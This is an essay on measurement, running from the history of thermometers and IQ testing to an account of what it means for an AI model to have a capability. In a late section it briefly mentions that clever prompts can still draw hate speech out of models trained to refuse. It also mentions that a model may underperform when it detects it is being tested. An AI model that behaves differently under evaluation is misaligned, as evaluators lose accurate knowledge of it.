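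Scientists could rely on a fixed point of temperature, such as boiling water, only after they had worked out the conditions that kept it fixed. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) describes how the Royal Society appointed a committee on thermometers in 1776, when the best instruments differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water. Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan authority on thermometers, spent four weeks shaking a flask to remove the air from some water, which then reached 112.2°C before boiling explosively. Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that ordinary water boiled at about 101.2°C in a glass vessel and 100°C in a metal one. The temperature of steam at a standard pressure was a better fixed point, although this was partly luck, because it depends on ordinary air containing dust.

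They also had to decide which thermometer to trust between the fixed points. We infer the temperature X from something we can see, such as the height Y of a column of mercury, using a law X = f(Y). To test that law, we would already need to know X, which requires a thermometer we trust. De Luc tried to avoid this circularity by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating the resulting temperature. At a calculated 40 degrees, halfway up an 80-degree scale, a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2. The results seemed to favour mercury, but they relied on De Luc's assumption that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming, which the chemist John Dalton rejected.

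In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tried a more modest test, checking whether thermometers of the same kind agreed when their construction varied. According to the tables in the NYU slides, when an air thermometer read 350°C, two mercury thermometers made with different glass read 354°C and 360.5°C. Two air thermometers containing air at different densities stayed within 0.3°C of each other up to about 340°C. Regnault's test needed no theory of heat, only the assumption that a real property has one value in a given situation. It showed that mercury thermometers couldn't all be right, but it didn't prove that air thermometers were, since instruments of one kind can agree and all be wrong.

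The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, accepted the air thermometer for practical work but wanted a scale that didn't depend on air. In 1848 Thomson, in *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale*, called the existing scale "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference". Thomson turned to Sadi Carnot's theory of an ideal engine, which does work as heat passes from a hot body to a cold one. How much work it gets from a given amount of heat depends only on the two temperatures, whether the engine runs on steam or air. After James Joule convinced Thomson that heat itself can turn into work, Thomson revised the definition in 1854:

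T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

Here Q₁ is the heat the engine takes in at temperature T₁, and Q₂ is the heat it gives out at T₂. If an ideal engine takes in 400 units of heat and gives out 300, the two absolute temperatures are in the ratio 4 to 3, whatever the engine contains.

Nobody can build an ideal engine, so Thomson and Joule had to connect the definition to real instruments. They measured how much real gases cool when they flow through a narrow opening, where an ideal gas would not cool, and calculated corrections. According to the NYU slides, the air thermometer was only about 0.4 degrees off the absolute scale at 300°C. The cooling experiment relied on thermometers, so the reasoning was circular again. But with a later method, physicists could treat the air thermometer as roughly right, calculate a correction, recalibrate the thermometer and repeat the process.

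Nobody now has to cite how warm something feels to justify a temperature reading. People still use the ordinary concept of warmth, and physics can explain where it misleads them. For example, a metal bench feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature because metal draws heat from the hand faster.

### A standard for measures of capability

"Temperature" could stop meaning felt warmth partly because independent instruments gave similar readings. When Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury, an air thermometer, an electrical thermometer and several alcohol thermometers all gave about −40°C. Nobody had proved that any of them was accurate at such temperatures, but they were unlikely to share a fault. The equivalent for AI capability would be different teams writing reasoning tests from different material and getting similar results for the same models. The comparisons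 by Desai and colleagues suggest that a shared label such as "reasoning" doesn't guarantee such agreement. Researchers can also copy Regnault by varying things that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of a question, and checking whether the scores change.

Laws also linked temperature to other quantities, including the pressure of a gas and the work done by an engine. A capability score that predicts only other benchmark scores is like a thermometer reading that predicts only the readings of other thermometers. A better score would predict other things, such as how often a model will finish a new kind of office project and how that rate will change if the project is twice as long.

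Thomson's temperature scale didn't depend on the properties of any one material. An index built from nine particular tests is more like a scale defined by mercury in one kind of glass, because replacing some of the tests can change the scores and even the order of the models. To match Thomson's scale, researchers would need a definition of capability that gave the same result for any suitable set of tests. They would also need a reason for calling a set suitable besides its giving the expected result.

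A measure can be useful without meeting all of these conditions. Thermoscopes could show which of two things was hotter, and Thomson thought the air thermometer good enough for practical purposes. But a thermoscope can't show that one bath is twice as hot as another, and the same limit applies to a benchmark that supports only a ranking.

### Doubts about the human sciences

Some philosophers doubt that the human sciences can follow the example of temperature. Anna Alexandrova, who writes about the science of well-being, uses the term "mixed claims" for empirical claims about causes or correlations in which the definition of some variable presupposes a value judgement. "Long commutes reduce well-being" is an example. Researchers can test it with a survey, but they first have to decide whether well-being is pleasure, satisfaction with one's life or something else, which is partly a question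 about what is good for people. Agreement between instruments can't settle that question, because even if ten surveys agreed perfectly about how satisfied people are, someone could still reasonably deny that being satisfied is the same as living well. Alexandrova thinks scientists can keep making mixed claims, but should state their value judgements openly and discuss them with the people affected.

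Temperature differs from general capability because we can measure it without making a value judgement. A thermometer reads 38.5°C, and a doctor separately judges that this is a fever. To calculate an index of general capability, someone must first decide how much each task matters. The claim that a model repaired 80 of 100 programs isn't mixed in Alexandrova's sense, at least if a program either runs correctly or doesn't. But if Curry is right that intelligence means being good at problems worth solving, "more training data makes models more intelligent" is a mixed claim. "More training data makes models more capable overall" may be one too, depending on how its author justifies the task weights. Even then, the value judgement may come from a concern such as harm to patients rather than from the ordinary concept of intelligence.

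Unlike water, people and AI developers can respond to being measured. Curry describes parents and children working on the skills that IQ tests rewarded, and developers can train a model on questions like those in a well-known benchmark. The model's score may then rise without a matching improvement in its other work, so a relationship between the two that held when the benchmark first came out may no longer hold. Air still expands as it did in Regnault's time, but researchers may have to recheck their benchmarks with each new generation of models.

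## Did psychology's intelligence tests escape the ordinary concept?

For more than a century, psychologists have tried to do for intelligence what physicists did for temperature. When Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published their first intelligence scale in 1905, they had little to check it against except children's ages, school records and people's opinions of who was clever. The makers of the first thermoscopes similarly relied on the sense of touch. This early reliance need not matter if psychologists can now justify their tests on other grounds, such as a theory of how the mind works or success in predicting what people will do.

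### How Binet and Simon chose their questions

Binet and Simon wanted to replace opinion with something more reliable. In 1904 the French government set up a commission on schooling for children with learning difficulties. It decided that no child should enter a special class without an examination, but it didn't say how to carry one out. Doctors relied on their impressions and often disagreed. *The Development of Intelligence in Children* (Binet and Simon, 1916), an English translation of their papers, mentions a child described in four certificates as an imbecile, an idiot, feeble-minded and degenerate.

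Psychologists still needed some idea of what to look for when they designed intelligence tests. In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, Binet (1905) equated intelligence with judgement, or good sense, and treated memory as separate. One reason was a girl who could remember far more than the researchers but seemed to them a classic case of "imbecility". No test could have shown that her memory didn't count as intelligence, and the researchers had already decided that she wasn't intelligent. They designed even their memory tests to bring out absurd answers, which they took as signs of poor judgement.

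They tried many questions and kept those that separated older children from younger ones. For example, five-year-olds couldn't explain how paper differs from cardboard or a fly from a butterfly, but eight out of nine seven-year-olds could explain at least one such difference.

A child's age is a more objective standard than a doctor's impression, but it is evidence about intelligence only if children become more intelligent as they grow. Binet and Simon took this for granted. When all the nine-year-olds passed one test but a tenth of the ten-year-olds failed it, they supposed that a few dull or distracted children had ended up in the older group. Other traits, such as height, also increase with age, so a link with age can't establish that a question tests intelligence.

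Teachers provided another standard. For the early trials, Binet and Simon asked them to pick only children of average intelligence, so the teachers' opinions helped determine what counted as normal. In 1911 they compared scores with school progress in an unselected group of about 100 children. Of the 24 who were behind at school, 14 scored below average for their age and only one scored above it. Akbay writes in *Psychometric Intelligence Research* that Binet and Simon also corrected their tests when the scores disagreed with outside standards such as teachers' assessments.

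Yet Binet and Simon didn't think teachers were very reliable. About forty teachers answered a questionnaire on how well they judged their pupils' intelligence. Some admitted to one or two mistakes in a career of ten to twenty years, while others thought they misjudged one child in three. Binet and Simon considered this disagreement the best argument for a precise method. They were also willing to trust a score over a school record. A twelve-year-old called Dufour had a normal score but was in a class for much younger children. He had missed a lot of school, and he soon began to catch up. This case fits Chang's principle for temperature well: people adopting a new standard should respect the old one but needn't always follow it.

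In 1911 Binet and Simon removed questions from their intelligence test that they thought depended on teaching, such as reciting the days of the week. But they kept one in which nine-year-olds had to name the months. Their distinction between intelligence and instruction may have been sensible, but they had no rule for where to draw it.

Binet and Simon sometimes gave more weight to a test's link with age than to their own ideas about intelligence. In 1905 they doubted that suggestibility could help measure intelligence, because they knew very intelligent people who were also credulous. By 1911 they had added a test of suggestibility. An examiner showed a child three pairs of lines in which the right-hand line was longer, followed by three pairs of equal lines. To pass, the child had to notice that at least two of the last three pairs were equal. One of ten eight-year-olds passed, compared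 with five of thirteen ten-year-olds. Binet and Simon still thought character and feeling affected the result, but the test separated the ages. They rejected an easier version because all the children passed it.

### How later tests inherited these choices

Henry Goddard, who brought the scale to the United States, at first thought it was too simple to grade intelligence. He writes in the introduction to Binet and Simon's book that he changed his mind after a trial, because the scale classified the children in his institution much as the staff did from experience.

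Lewis Terman of Stanford University then produced the Stanford-Binet scale, choosing questions so that the average child at each age would score 100. The 1916 scores came close to a bell curve, and Terman concluded that intelligence itself varies continuously, without sharp divisions between the bright and the dull. But Akbay explains that the curve came largely from the selection of questions, since a different mix of easy and hard ones would have given a different shape. By 1937 Terman and his colleague Maud Merrill accepted that they had to assume a bell curve to give the scale equal units, which they compared to lifting oneself over a fence by one's bootstraps.

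Terman and Merrill also removed questions that favoured one sex. In the 1916 results, girls had done slightly better than boys before the age of 14, and boys slightly better afterwards. Yet Terman had earlier cited the fact that skilled professionals scored higher than unskilled workers as evidence that the test was valid. He couldn't determine from the scores alone that a difference between the sexes was a fault in the test while a difference between occupations was a success, so he needed prior beliefs about which groups really differed in intelligence.

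### Spearman's general factor

In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (Spearman, 1904), the British psychologist Charles Spearman looked for a relationship between intelligence and the ability to tell one sensation from another. He rejected complex tasks like Binet's and chose the simplest mental act that still seemed to him intellectual. The 24 oldest children of a village school in Berkshire came to his house and compared musical notes, shades of grey and weights. For each sense, he looked for the smallest difference that a child could judge correctly about eight times in ten.

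He still had to compare these results with other assessments, which for the village children included the schoolmaster's opinion and another pupil's view of who had common sense outside school. One side of the comparison therefore relied on everyday judgement, even though the paper's stated aim was to measure intelligence objectively.

Spearman's more important finding, that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, didn't depend on such opinions. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. They describe its strength with correlations, where 0 means two sets of scores have no linear relationship and 1 means they rise together perfectly. Spearman invented factor analysis to explain the pattern. In its simplest form, it treats every test score as depending partly on one general factor, called g, and partly on something specific to that test. A test's loading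 is its correlation with g.

Suppose that vocabulary and arithmetic scores correlate at 0.56, vocabulary and puzzles at 0.48, and arithmetic and puzzles at 0.42. If g accounts for all three correlations, each must equal the product of two loadings. To find the loading of vocabulary, we multiply its two correlations and divide by the third:

(0.56 × 0.48) ÷ 0.42 = 0.64

This is the square of the loading, so the loading is 0.8. The same method gives 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for puzzles.

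This barely tests the theory, because we can find loadings to fit almost any three positive correlations. A fourth test makes a fit harder to find. If a memory test has a loading of 0.5, it should correlate at 0.40 with vocabulary, 0.35 with arithmetic and 0.30 with puzzles. If it doesn't, one factor isn't enough to explain the correlations. When such predictions succeed, it can seem that we have discovered a general ability. Spearman thought of g as more than a statistic and connected it with "mental energy", according to Science News' *Essence of g*.

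### The same correlations without a general ability

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that such correlations could arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind contains 10,000 small elements, such as particular habits and associations, and strength in one does not predict strength in another. Each test draws on a random selection of these elements, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in them.

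Let vocabulary draw on 64% of the elements, arithmetic on 49% and puzzles on 36%. Vocabulary then uses 6,400 elements and arithmetic uses 4,900. Because each selection is random, we expect the two tests to share 64% of 49% of the elements, which is 3,136. Their expected correlation is the number of shared elements divided by the square root of 6,400 × 4,900:

3,136 ÷ 5,600 = 0.56

This is the same as taking the square root of the product of the two shares, which also gives the other correlations.

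| Pair of tests | Correlation | With one general factor | With Godfrey Thomson's elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and arithmetic | 0.56 | 0.8 × 0.7 | √(0.64 × 0.49) |
| Vocabulary and puzzles | 0.48 | 0.8 × 0.6 | √(0.64 × 0.36) |
| Arithmetic and puzzles | 0.42 | 0.7 × 0.6 | √(0.49 × 0.36) |

The fourth test doesn't help us choose, because if memory draws on 25% of the elements, its expected correlations are again 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. A psychologist could still calculate a general factor from these scores, but it would only summarise a person's strength across thousands of unrelated elements. We therefore can't tell from the correlations alone whether a general ability exists, and the same is true of correlations among AI models' scores.

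### A cause or a summary

Psychologists who treat g as a real cause have looked for it in the brain. Since 2007 some have defended the parieto-frontal integration theory, which links differences in g to 14 brain areas, mostly towards the front and top, and to the connections between them. Akbay describes a 1988 study in which people with higher scores showed less brain activity while solving abstract puzzles, as if their brains were more efficient. Other results were less consistent. In one study, men who were better at mathematics showed more activity while answering mathematics questions, but in women ability and activity were not significantly related.

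Even consistent results would not settle the matter, because if vocabulary, reasoning and memory each depend on features of the brain, any average of the three will correlate with those features too. Researchers would need to find something that affects all the abilities and explain how it does so.

In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation, called mutualism, in which abilities start out unrelated and help one another to grow. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more explanations and so learns to reason better, and a child who reasons well can work out what more new words mean. In a simplified version with two abilities, their final levels x₁ and x₂ are:

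x₁ = K₁ + Mx₂

x₂ = K₂ + Mx₁

K₁ and K₂ are the levels the abilities would reach on their own, and M is how much each helps the other. If K₁ and K₂ are unrelated across children and vary equally, the final levels will have a correlation of 2M ÷ (1 + M²). When M is 0.3, the correlation is 0.55, although there was no general ability at the start. Rogier Kievit and colleagues found some support for this idea in 2017. Among 785 adolescents and young adults, those with better vocabulary at the start improved more in reasoning, and those with better reasoning improved more in vocabulary.

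In *What Is IQ?*, Kovacs and Conway (2019) defend process overlap theory, which holds that a test draws on several mental processes. Some are specific to verbal or spatial tasks, while others, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions, are used much more widely. Tests correlate because they share these widely used processes. The theory resembles Godfrey Thomson's model, except that the overlap isn't random and weakness in a shared process can limit performance on many different tests. This does not imply that any one process is general intelligence.

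For Kovacs and Conway, IQ is an index of specific abilities, not a reflection of a general ability underneath them. A consumer price index rises because prices rise, but it doesn't make bread more expensive. Likewise, on their view, a high IQ doesn't explain why someone solved a puzzle.

If g is a real cause, researchers could choose tests by how strongly they depend on it, even when the results contradict people's ideas about which tasks require intelligence. But if IQ is a summary, someone has to decide which abilities to include and how much each should count, as with an index of AI capability.

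### Intelligence as what the tests test

Edwin Boring's 1923 definition seems to avoid that decision. He argued that measurable intelligence should, at least to begin with, mean the capacity to do well in an intelligence test. He knew the everyday concept was broader and would have preferred a more technical word. When critics complained that timed tests were unfair to slow but careful people, he compared them to cars climbing a hill in low gear. He said their carefulness might be a valuable ability, but it wasn't intelligence "as the tests test it".

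In 2014 van der Maas, Kees-Jan Kan and Denny Borsboom defended the slogan on different grounds. If mutualism is right, they argued, g is an index with no causal role, and a total score on an intelligence test is just a weighted sum. It would then make no sense to search for the gene or brain region behind g, or to ask which of two indices captures true intelligence. The choice between indices would be practical and should depend mainly on which one predicts better.

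Even if we accept the slogan, we still have to decide which tests are intelligence tests. Suppose someone proposes adding a 100-metre sprint. We could refuse because running fast doesn't take intelligence, but that relies on the ordinary concept. We could refuse because sprint times hardly correlate with the other scores, but that only shows that sprinting is unlike the existing tests, which somebody had to choose. Or we could refuse because sprint times don't help predict whatever we want to predict. Van der Maas and colleagues could give this last reason, and it doesn't need the ordinary concept. But if we rely on it, a school and a fire service might reasonably use different indices, and neither index would have a special claim to the name "intelligence".

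Psychologists have often wanted to claim more than this. In 1974 the philosophers Ned Block and Gerald Dworkin accused them of wanting to hold two incompatible positions. Defining intelligence as whatever the tests measure is a convenient reply to someone who asks for proof that they measure intelligence. But someone who then says that a child is failing at school for lack of intelligence is treating it as a real property that explains the failure, and a definition can't justify doing that.

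### The charge of circular refinement

Early thermoscopes had a similar problem because, as Block and Dworkin point out, they responded to air pressure as well as heat. Physicists eventually understood why, and could build thermometers that avoided the error. Psychologists can see that IQ scores may also reflect motivation, schooling and familiarity with tests, but they have no comparable theory for working out how much to subtract for each.

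Akbay argues that intelligence testing was circular and did not make this kind of progress, a pattern Akbay calls "degenerate bootstrapping". Binet and Simon checked their scale against school performance. The 1916 Stanford-Binet was based on that scale, and Terman and Merrill checked their 1937 revision against the 1916 version. David Wechsler, whose own tests became the main rival to the Stanford-Binet, asked why school progress should count as evidence for a test meant to improve on teachers' judgement, but he then relied on the same kinds of evidence himself. Akbay adds that the content and format of the leading tests have changed little in a century, although psychologists have made them more reliable and less biased.

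Akbay thinks factor analysis doesn't remove the circularity, because the factors come from the same scores. Researchers must also interpret the factors themselves. They call one "verbal ability", for example, after looking at the questions in the tests that load on it. Brain research may not help if scientists judge each new brain measure by how well it agrees with IQ.

Circular reasoning isn't always a fault. Physicists also had to use thermometers to improve thermometers, but independent instruments agreed and temperature helped explain other things. The best reply to Akbay is therefore that IQ predicts things outside the tests.

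### What the scores predict

IQ scores predict school results very well, which is useful to a school that wants to know who may need help. In a large English study, general ability at age 11 had a correlation of 0.81 with overall results in the national GCSE exams at 16. But Akbay points out that school exams and IQ tests contain similar tasks, and Binet and Simon used schools as a standard from the start. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that IQ tests measure anything broader than academic ability.

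Job performance is a more independent check on the tests, and psychologists have lowered their estimates of how well the tests predict it. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. This was higher than the correlations in the original studies, partly because of a statistical correction for limited data. Researchers usually have performance ratings only for people who were hired, and their scores often vary less than those of all applicants, which lowers the correlation. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had corrected too much for this, and revised the estimate to 0.31. In 2024 Sackett and other colleagues combined 113 studies from this century, covering 40,740 people, and obtained 0.22 after corrections. Akbay, relying on older sources, gives about 0.2.

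A correlation of 0.22 is modest, but a large employer might still find it useful. If scores and performance follow bell curves, about 62% of people in the top fifth of scores would perform above average, compared with 38% of those in the bottom fifth. An employer who relied on the score alone would misjudge many people.

The measure of job performance also matters, and most studies use supervisors' ratings. A 1998 review of research on salespeople found that general cognitive ability correlated at 0.40 with supervisors' ratings but only 0.04 with sales. Supervisors may have noticed useful work that sales figures don't measure, such as helping colleagues. They may also have given higher ratings to people who seemed clever. If so, the tests were partly predicting the everyday judgements of intelligence they were supposed to replace.

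Some evidence avoids this weakness. Lawrence Whalley and Ian Deary traced people who had taken a mental test at school in Aberdeen in 1932, at about age 11. Those who scored 15 points lower than others were about a fifth less likely to be alive at 76, an outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of who is clever. Wealth, education and childhood health may explain part of the relationship, but the scores do predict something besides other test results and teachers' views.

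Akbay's criticism is therefore too strong if it means that IQ scores are informative only about IQ tests. It is more convincing as a criticism of how psychologists explain the scores. An insurer could use a test score to predict how long people will live without calling it a measure of intelligence or having any theory of what it measures. Parental income also predicts success at school and work, and nobody concludes that it measures intelligence. So psychologists need a further argument to show that the score measures intelligence, either from a theory of the abilities involved or from the ordinary meaning of "intelligence".

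### When scores rose and judgements didn't

IQ scores have diverged from everyday judgements of intelligence most clearly over time. Publishers reset the average score to 100 with each new edition of a test, which hides any change in how well people do. In 1984 the political scientist James Flynn compared the results of people who had taken both old and new editions. They usually scored higher on the old ones, which meant that average performance had risen since those editions came out. Flynn calculated that Americans had gained almost 14 points between 1932 and 1978. A 2015 review by Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek covered nearly four million people in 31 countries and found an average gain of about 2.8 points per decade over roughly a century. Scores have since stopped rising or begun to fall in some countries, including Norway.

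In the Netherlands, young men's average score on a test of abstract puzzles rose by about 20 points between 1952 and 1982. The average young man in 1982 would have outscored about 90% of those tested in 1952. Flynn argued that if the Dutch had really become so much more intelligent, someone would have noticed a cultural renaissance, and nobody had. He also calculated that the average American of 1900 would have an IQ of between 50 and 70 by modern standards. A score below about 70 can contribute to a diagnosis of intellectual disability today, but few people would describe most of their great-grandparents as intellectually disabled.

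If a difference as large as the Dutch one affected everything that people call intelligence, parents, teachers and employers ought to have noticed it, because they deal with several generations at once. This is so even if people judge intelligence by comparison with others of their own time, as Curry's account suggests, and nobody stands out when everyone improves together.

The gains were also uneven. Between 1947 and 2002, American children's scores on Wechsler's test rose by about 24 points on questions that ask how two things are alike, but by only about 4 on vocabulary and 2 on arithmetic. Flynn attributes this to people learning to see the world in scientific categories. An American asked in 1900 what dogs and rabbits have in common might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, but the answer that earns full marks is that both are mammals.

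Binet and Simon had found something similar in Paris. They asked about fifteen schoolchildren how a fly is like an ant and how blood is like a poppy. Most insisted that the two things weren't alike, and Binet and Simon were amazed at how hard the children found the questions. They suggested that practical life draws attention to differences, while people notice resemblances mainly in scientific studies. If they and Flynn are right, scores on such questions partly measure a habit of thought that spread with schooling and office work. People can acquire this habit without getting better at running a farm or settling a quarrel.

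Psychologists' responses to the gains in test scores between generations depend on which concept of intelligence they are using. Someone who dismisses the gains because our great-grandparents plainly weren't stupid is still using everyday judgement to correct the test. In 2004, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues gave a different reason for caution, based on the pattern of scores. They checked several sets of results for measurement invariance, the condition that a test relates to the underlying ability in the same way in every group that takes it. The condition failed between generations. People with the same underlying abilities could be expected to score differently on some of the tests depending on when they took them, so the rise in scores couldn't simply be a rise in those abilities.

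## What is it for an AI model to be able to do something?

Psychologists ran into trouble when they used intelligence to explain people's scores. Someone testing an AI model could avoid that trouble by asking only what the model is able to do. We often say what something can do without implying that it is intelligent, as when we say that a warmer atmosphere can hold more moisture. But it isn't obvious what makes such a claim true of an AI model, which may solve a problem once and then fail when someone rewords it.

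In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin draw on the philosophy of human abilities to propose that, roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They mainly discuss large language models, and one of their examples is adding two positive two-digit integers.

### What an evaluator has to fix first

Even a precise-sounding claim like "this model can add two-digit integers" requires an evaluator to make several choices before testing it. They must first decide what the task includes, such as whether a rough answer is good enough and whether the model must also handle numbers written as words.

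The evaluator then needs queries and a success condition. Here each query is a pair of numbers, such as (23, 34), and the model succeeds if its output matches their sum, 57. There are 90 positive two-digit integers, which make 8,100 possible pairs. A success condition can also apply to the model's internal processing, for instance by requiring the model to represent the carried digit.

It is less clear what counts as part of the model. At its core, a language model is a mathematical function. It takes a list of tokens (short pieces of text, such as a word or a group of digits) and scores every token in its vocabulary on how well it would fit next. To get an answer to 23 + 34, we also need a program that splits the question into tokens and a procedure for choosing the next token from the scores. Commercial products add hidden instructions, content filters and sometimes tools such as a calculator,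 and nearly every model can add if the calculator counts as part of it.

Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the core function and treat everything else as background conditions, a choice they regard as largely a convention. They count something as part of the model if it stays the same in every evaluation. So a core function might be unable to add even though the product built on it can. These claims don't contradict each other because they are about different things.

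The most important background condition is usually the prompt. "What is 23 + 34?" is only one way of turning the pair (23, 34) into text. How the text is split into tokens can also matter, and *Tokenization counts* (2024) treats the direction in which a program groups digits as a condition to control when testing addition. Another condition is what the model has already been told. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) defines three capabilities for a single task: doing it with no help on the earlier steps, with correct help, and with false help. For 27 + 35, we could say nothing about the units digits, tell the model that they add up to 12, or tell it that they add up to 13. The model may have a different success rate each time, so someone has to decide which rate to report as its ability to add.

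### Why a correct answer isn't enough

To test whether a model can add, we need to ask it for many sums, because it could get one right by chance. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program, UNIFORM, that picks every token at random whatever the question. It will occasionally print 57 when someone asks for 23 + 34.

A model may also fail at a task it can do because of the prompt, just as a person who can tell Ming vases from forgeries may get them wrong in poor light. According to *a survey on GPT-3* (2022), GPT-3 got 76.9% of two-digit additions right when the prompt contained no solved examples, and 100% when it contained several. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, suggests that examples help the model adapt to the task, or at least recognise it. Some later models hardly need examples. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025),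 a far smaller model, Gemma-2-2b-it, got 98.3% of three-digit additions right with no examples and 98.6% with two.

These considerations suggest that a model can do something if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most AI researchers implicitly accept this view, but they consider it too generous, because a model can succeed by coincidence. If we tell a model to output 57 whatever we ask, and then ask for 23 + 34, it will give the right answer without adding the numbers.

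*Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) describes a more realistic case. GPT-3.5 had to add three-digit numbers in base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten. The sum 236 + 321 is 557 in both base 9 and base 10, because no column carries. A program that always added in base 10 would therefore be right for about 13.5% of all pairs of three-digit base-9 numbers. GPT-3.5 scored 8.8% when it had no examples, so its correct answers are no evidence that it could add in base 9.

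### What counts as trying

To exclude coincidences, Harding and Sharadin adapt the conditional analysis of ability, which goes back at least to the philosopher G. E. Moore in 1910. In its simple form, it holds that a person can do something if they would do it were they to try. For AI models, Harding and Sharadin propose that a model can do X if there is some set of background conditions in which the following holds reliably across the queries:

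*If the model's output is best explained by its being directed at X, then the model succeeds at X.*

They call the first half of this conditional "trying", but their account doesn't depend on whether that is the right word, so the model doesn't need a will or any desires.

An explanation of an output should predict what would happen if the input were different, so one proposed behavioural test of whether a model is doing X, such as addition, has two parts. The output should change when the input changes in a way that is relevant to X, and stay the same when the change is irrelevant. If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, and asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. A model following an instruction to print 57 fails the first part, and one printing random numbers between 50 and 60 fails the second.

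A model can pass this test and still get the sum wrong. If it always omits the carry, it will answer 52 for 27 + 35. Its answer will change when the numbers change and stay the same when the question is reworded, so the model is trying to add and failing, which counts against its having the ability.

When testing addition, the evaluator has to count a change to the problem as relevant only if it alters the sum. Otherwise, a model that adds perfectly would seem to fail the first part of the test when 23 + 34 becomes 24 + 33, because its output would stay the same. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) mentions models that are good at ordinary addition but do poorly when the problem uses unfamiliar symbols, or give a different answer when someone swaps the two numbers. Harding and Sharadin would consider only changes that could come up when people use the model. A shopkeeper will enter sums in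 either order, but probably won't use invented digits.

In a full evaluation, the evaluator discards every output that fails the test for trying and calculates the success rate on the rest. Suppose a model answers 100 sums, the evaluator discards 40 of the answers, and 57 of the other 60 are correct. The model succeeds in 95% of its attempts but only 57% of the time overall. Harding and Sharadin say the evidence weakens as the evaluator discards more outputs. They also want the evaluator to register the test in advance, which makes it harder to excuse a favourite model's mistakes by deciding afterwards that it wasn't trying.

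### Does the method matter?

*Learning to Execute* (2014) points out that a model could simply memorise the sums of all two-digit numbers. Such a model would pass the behavioural test, since its answers would change with the numbers and not with the wording. Harding and Sharadin describe a similar case, in which a person has memorised every Ming vase, and think it fair to say that this person can detect forgeries. But if a model had memorised only half the pairs, we could expose it by asking about the other half.

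Researchers disagree about how language models add. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) concludes that they write the answer from left to right and look only one digit ahead to guess whether a column will carry. This works fairly well when adding two numbers but much less well with four. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) finds groups of artificial neurons that each handle one digit position, and takes this as evidence of a structured process that goes beyond rules of thumb.

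An evaluator who cares only about correct sums doesn't have to settle this dispute, but it can help them choose queries. In 48 + 53, the tens digits add up to 9, so the answer has a hundreds digit only because the units carry. A model that looks only one digit ahead, at the tens, has to guess the hundreds digit. The tens digits add up to 9 in about a tenth of the 8,100 pairs, so a model could score above 90% without a reliable way of doing such sums.

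### Prompts, refusals and further training

The conditional analysis separates two ways a prompt can improve a score. Solved examples can get a model to try the right task, while asking it to work step by step can make it more likely to succeed when it tries. Harding and Sharadin therefore think we should compare models under the conditions in which each does best, even though giving them all the same prompt seems fair. Each model must still be trying to do the task, which rules out a prompt that contains the answer.

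One difficulty is that a single good prompt can establish that a model has an ability, but no search can prove that it lacks one, because a better prompt might exist that nobody has thought of. Strictly, "this model can't add" means only that evaluators have looked for conditions under which it adds and haven't found any. A comparison between two models is unfair if evaluators searched harder with one than with the other.

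The conditional analysis deals with refusals more easily. Developers use people's preferences between outputs to train models to refuse harmful requests. Afterwards a model produces hate speech in far fewer situations, but a cleverly written prompt can often still elicit it. On the conditional analysis, the training has made the model try less often but has left its ability intact. Similarly, if a homework assistant refuses to do a child's sums, we can't tell from its refusals whether it can add. A model may also underperform on a test for other reasons, such as having learned to behave differently when it detects one.

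Some abilities appear only after further training. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023), a version of GPT-3 called Davinci scored 2% on an addition test with no examples in the prompt. Training on plain sums raised its score to 34%, and training on sums with every step written out raised it to 99.5%. We could say that the training brought out an ability the model already had, or that it taught the model to add.

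Harding and Sharadin treat the retrained model as a new one, because a little more training doesn't differ in kind from the original training. But if a model needs very little extra training to show an ability, they take this as indirect evidence that the original model already had it. They suggest measuring how hard an ability is to bring out by the amount of computing needed. This is a sensible proposal, but it gives a scale without marking the point where eliciting an ability becomes teaching it.

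### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A model that could write hate speech but almost never tries has the capability without the propensity. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that the two need different mathematics. They start from a standard formula for the probability that a test-taker with capability θ succeeds on a question of difficulty b:

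P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The number a fixes how sharply the probability rises. When capability equals difficulty, the probability is 0.5, and more capability always increases it.

With a propensity, a model can have too much as well as too little. Suppose a model has to choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the second is best. A reckless model will take the third and an overcautious one the first. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each question a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and multiply two curves:

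P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the propensity, and A makes the probability reach 1 in the middle of the band. If we remove the upper limit, the formula becomes the one for capability, so in this framework a capability is the special case in which more is never worse.

Researchers tested twelve models on four propensities, including risk aversion and a readiness to answer questions beyond their knowledge. Most models shifted in the direction they were instructed to. Without such instructions, Llama 3.2 was strongly risk-seeking, scoring −2.79, where −3 was the most extreme level the researchers tried to induce.

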